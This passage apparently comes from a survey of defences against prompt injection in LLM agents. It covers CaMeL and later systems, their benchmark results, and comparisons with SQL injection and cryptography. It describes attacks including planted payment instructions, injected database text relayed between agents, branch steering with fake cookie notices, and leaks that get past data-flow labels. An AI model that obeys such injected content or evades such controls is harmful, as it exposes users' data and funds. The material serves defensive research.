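Several groups have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues used in their re-tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same figures for a small model, GPT-4o-mini. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on the banking tasks. It completed 18 of 48 with its policies on and about twice as many with them off, but some attacks succeeded when the policies were off.

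Tasks fail for two main reasons. First, the privileged model has to write its whole program before it sees any data, so it cannot respond to something unexpected in a file. It also needs to know in advance what form each tool's output will take, and the benchmark's standard descriptions omit this. Second, the policies block some actions the user asked for. If a user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a certain file, the payee's details come from an untrusted source, so a strict policy blocks the payment.

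The choice of policy makes a large difference to how many tasks an agent can complete. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on the same enforcement system, FORGE. One came from FIDES, an earlier system that tracks how untrusted and confidential data spread through an agent's work. The other set rules for individual actions and their inputs. With the second policy, the agent completed almost twice as many tasks, and attacks succeeded at a similar rate.

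| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| CaMeL, in *AgentSys* | 0% | 30.0% |
| CaMeL with policies, banking tasks, in Garby and colleagues | None | 37.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with rules for individual actions | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two FORGE rows include a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request. With that defence alone, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time. The rows are not strictly comparable because the models and set-ups differ, and the CaMeL figures come from researchers testing rival systems. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 tasks. It lets the model choose each step after seeing the previous result, and attacks on it rarely succeeded.

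Some designers openly accept the loss of usefulness. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes designs by 11 researchers that constrain agents in ways that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". This leaves an attacker with fewer functions to misuse.

### Closing gaps in the guarantee

Such a guarantee depends on the interpreter correctly tracking which data is secret, and Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL does this. For example, a program might first record that a customer is rich, then correct the record if the customer's secret balance is below some threshold. If the balance is high, the program skips the correction, and CaMeL never marks the record as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the record, which reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also reruns failed programs, and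 each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether the policy blocked it.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved, with a computer checking each step, that data with a forbidden label cannot influence protected results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers any program in the language, including those a model writes while it works. Developers can let a program declare untrusted data trustworthy, but the declaration must be explicit, so that a reviewer can find it.

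Garby and colleagues' agent for LLMbda completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a false payment request. Data tracking cannot distinguish such a request from a real bill, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file's instructions. They note that CaMeL's developers had encountered the same attack and placed it outside their threat model.

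They also separated the attacks that the fixed plan defeats from those that need the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task with an attack, a sensible plan for the task never uses the tools that the attack needs. A high score on this benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a system can handle the other third, which are harder. The easy cases included an exception, in which a user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction it found in the file, so with the policies off, the attacker regained control.

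*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan before any step runs. Suppose a company requires approval before its security assistant disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the privileged model, which can add the approval and try again. The diagram treats loops cautiously, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

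### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

Companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent runs CaMeL. In the demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database in which an attacker had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent then summarised the details in a request for a third agent to send them to a colleague. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the details to the attacker.

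Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which that model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

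These were the benchmark's fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the argument for multi-CaMeL rests more on its design than on these scores. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran multi-CaMeL without policies, which understates how much it reduces usefulness. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. If stronger models continue to lose less, better planning will recover part of the lost usefulness.

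Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), the privileged model writes a plan with branches for everything the agent might meet, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Of 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected system completed 31 with a single plan. It completed 62 (57%) when a task counted as solved if any of five plans worked, but a real user would need some way to pick the right plan.

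An attacker still cannot add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one attack, they placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dealing with cookie notices. In another, they used an older kind of adversarial example, altering an advertisement's pixels so that the quarantined model gave the wrong place to click. Both attacks got past the researchers' extra checks. Policies are also hard to apply here because the same click action can close a window or send a payment.

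### Why SQL injection is easier to fix

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Many websites built commands in SQL, a language for instructing databases, by pasting a visitor's text into a template. A visitor could therefore type something that the database would run as a new command. Developers now use parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

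In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, argued that prompt injection may never have a fix as clean as the one for SQL injection. A database can handle commands and data separately, and parameterised queries enforce that separation. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train it to prefer some instructions or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology makes no distinction between instructions and data.

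David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special access, and recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more access than that person has. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't open the user's files. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system's designer should perhaps not use a language model.

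OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) takes a similar view but relies more on training. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can act on any website. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to look for injections, then trained the agent to resist the ones it found. In one example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. This is close to the adversarial training that language models have lacked, though the announcement gives no success rates from before and after the training. OpenAI says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees challenging.

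CaMeL shows that such guarantees are possible, but for a narrower product. It restores the separation between commands and data outside the model, using an interpreter in the role that the database has in parameterised queries. Websites lose nothing when parameterised queries stop visitors' names from acting as commands, because no website wants them to. But people often want an assistant to act on what an email says, and then the data have to influence the actions. For those tasks, the weakness comes partly from what users ask for, and a better model or interpreter would remove only some of it.

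The history of SQL injection also shows that developers do not adopt a good fix just because it exists. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of leaks led developers to adopt better defaults.

### What cryptography has that machine learning lacks

Attackers also move second against a cipher, but the defender keeps the advantage because breaking the cipher takes far more work than using it. A 128-bit key for AES, the standard cipher, has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Moving to a 256-bit key raises the number of rounds of scrambling from 10 to 14, so encryption takes roughly 40% more work, while the number of possible keys is squared. In Howe and colleagues' measurements of adversarial training, by contrast, the attacker's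 work rose more slowly than the defender's.

This advantage depends on a secret key, which makes decryption easy for its owner and leaves everyone else to search for it. A photograph classifier or a public chatbot has to work for people who share no secret with it, including attackers. A cipher also gives an attacker no hint of progress, because a key with one wrong bit produces the same kind of nonsense as a random key. A neural network has to respond to patterns in its input, and an attacker can see from its responses whether a change helped.

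Cryptographers can also say exactly what counts as a break. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer, or of when an altered picture still shows a cat, so a proof has nothing precise to refer to. The digital signatures that protect the classifier in one constructed task avoid this problem, but they establish only who sent a message, not whether it is true or safe to act on, and CaMeL's labels have the same limit.

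The contrast with cryptography is only partial. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, and people trust it because many years of attacks have failed. Attackers also bypass ciphers by stealing keys or deceiving the people who hold them. Cryptography gave defenders the advantage on a narrow, well-defined problem. CaMeL follows the same strategy by moving the security decision from a large model to a small set of exact rules.

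### Policies, approvals and harmful answers

Someone has to write those rules and keep them up to date. A policy that is too loose lets attacks through, while a strict one makes the assistant ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies, and points out that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

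*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore measures how many human approvals an agent needs. FIDES needed about 40% fewer than a simpler agent with the same kind of tracking, and completed a similar share of tasks. Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when it plans, needed even fewer. Fewer requests should make people more careful with each one, but the experiments did not test whether people made the right decisions.

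None of these systems helps when the harm is the model's answer itself. If a user asks for a summary of a report, an attacker who wrote part of the report can make the quarantined model give the user a false summary, even though the plan runs as intended. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the privileged model receives the harmful request as a trusted instruction. Separating instructions from data cannot stop a model from telling a user how to make a weapon, so developers still depend on safeguards to prevent that.
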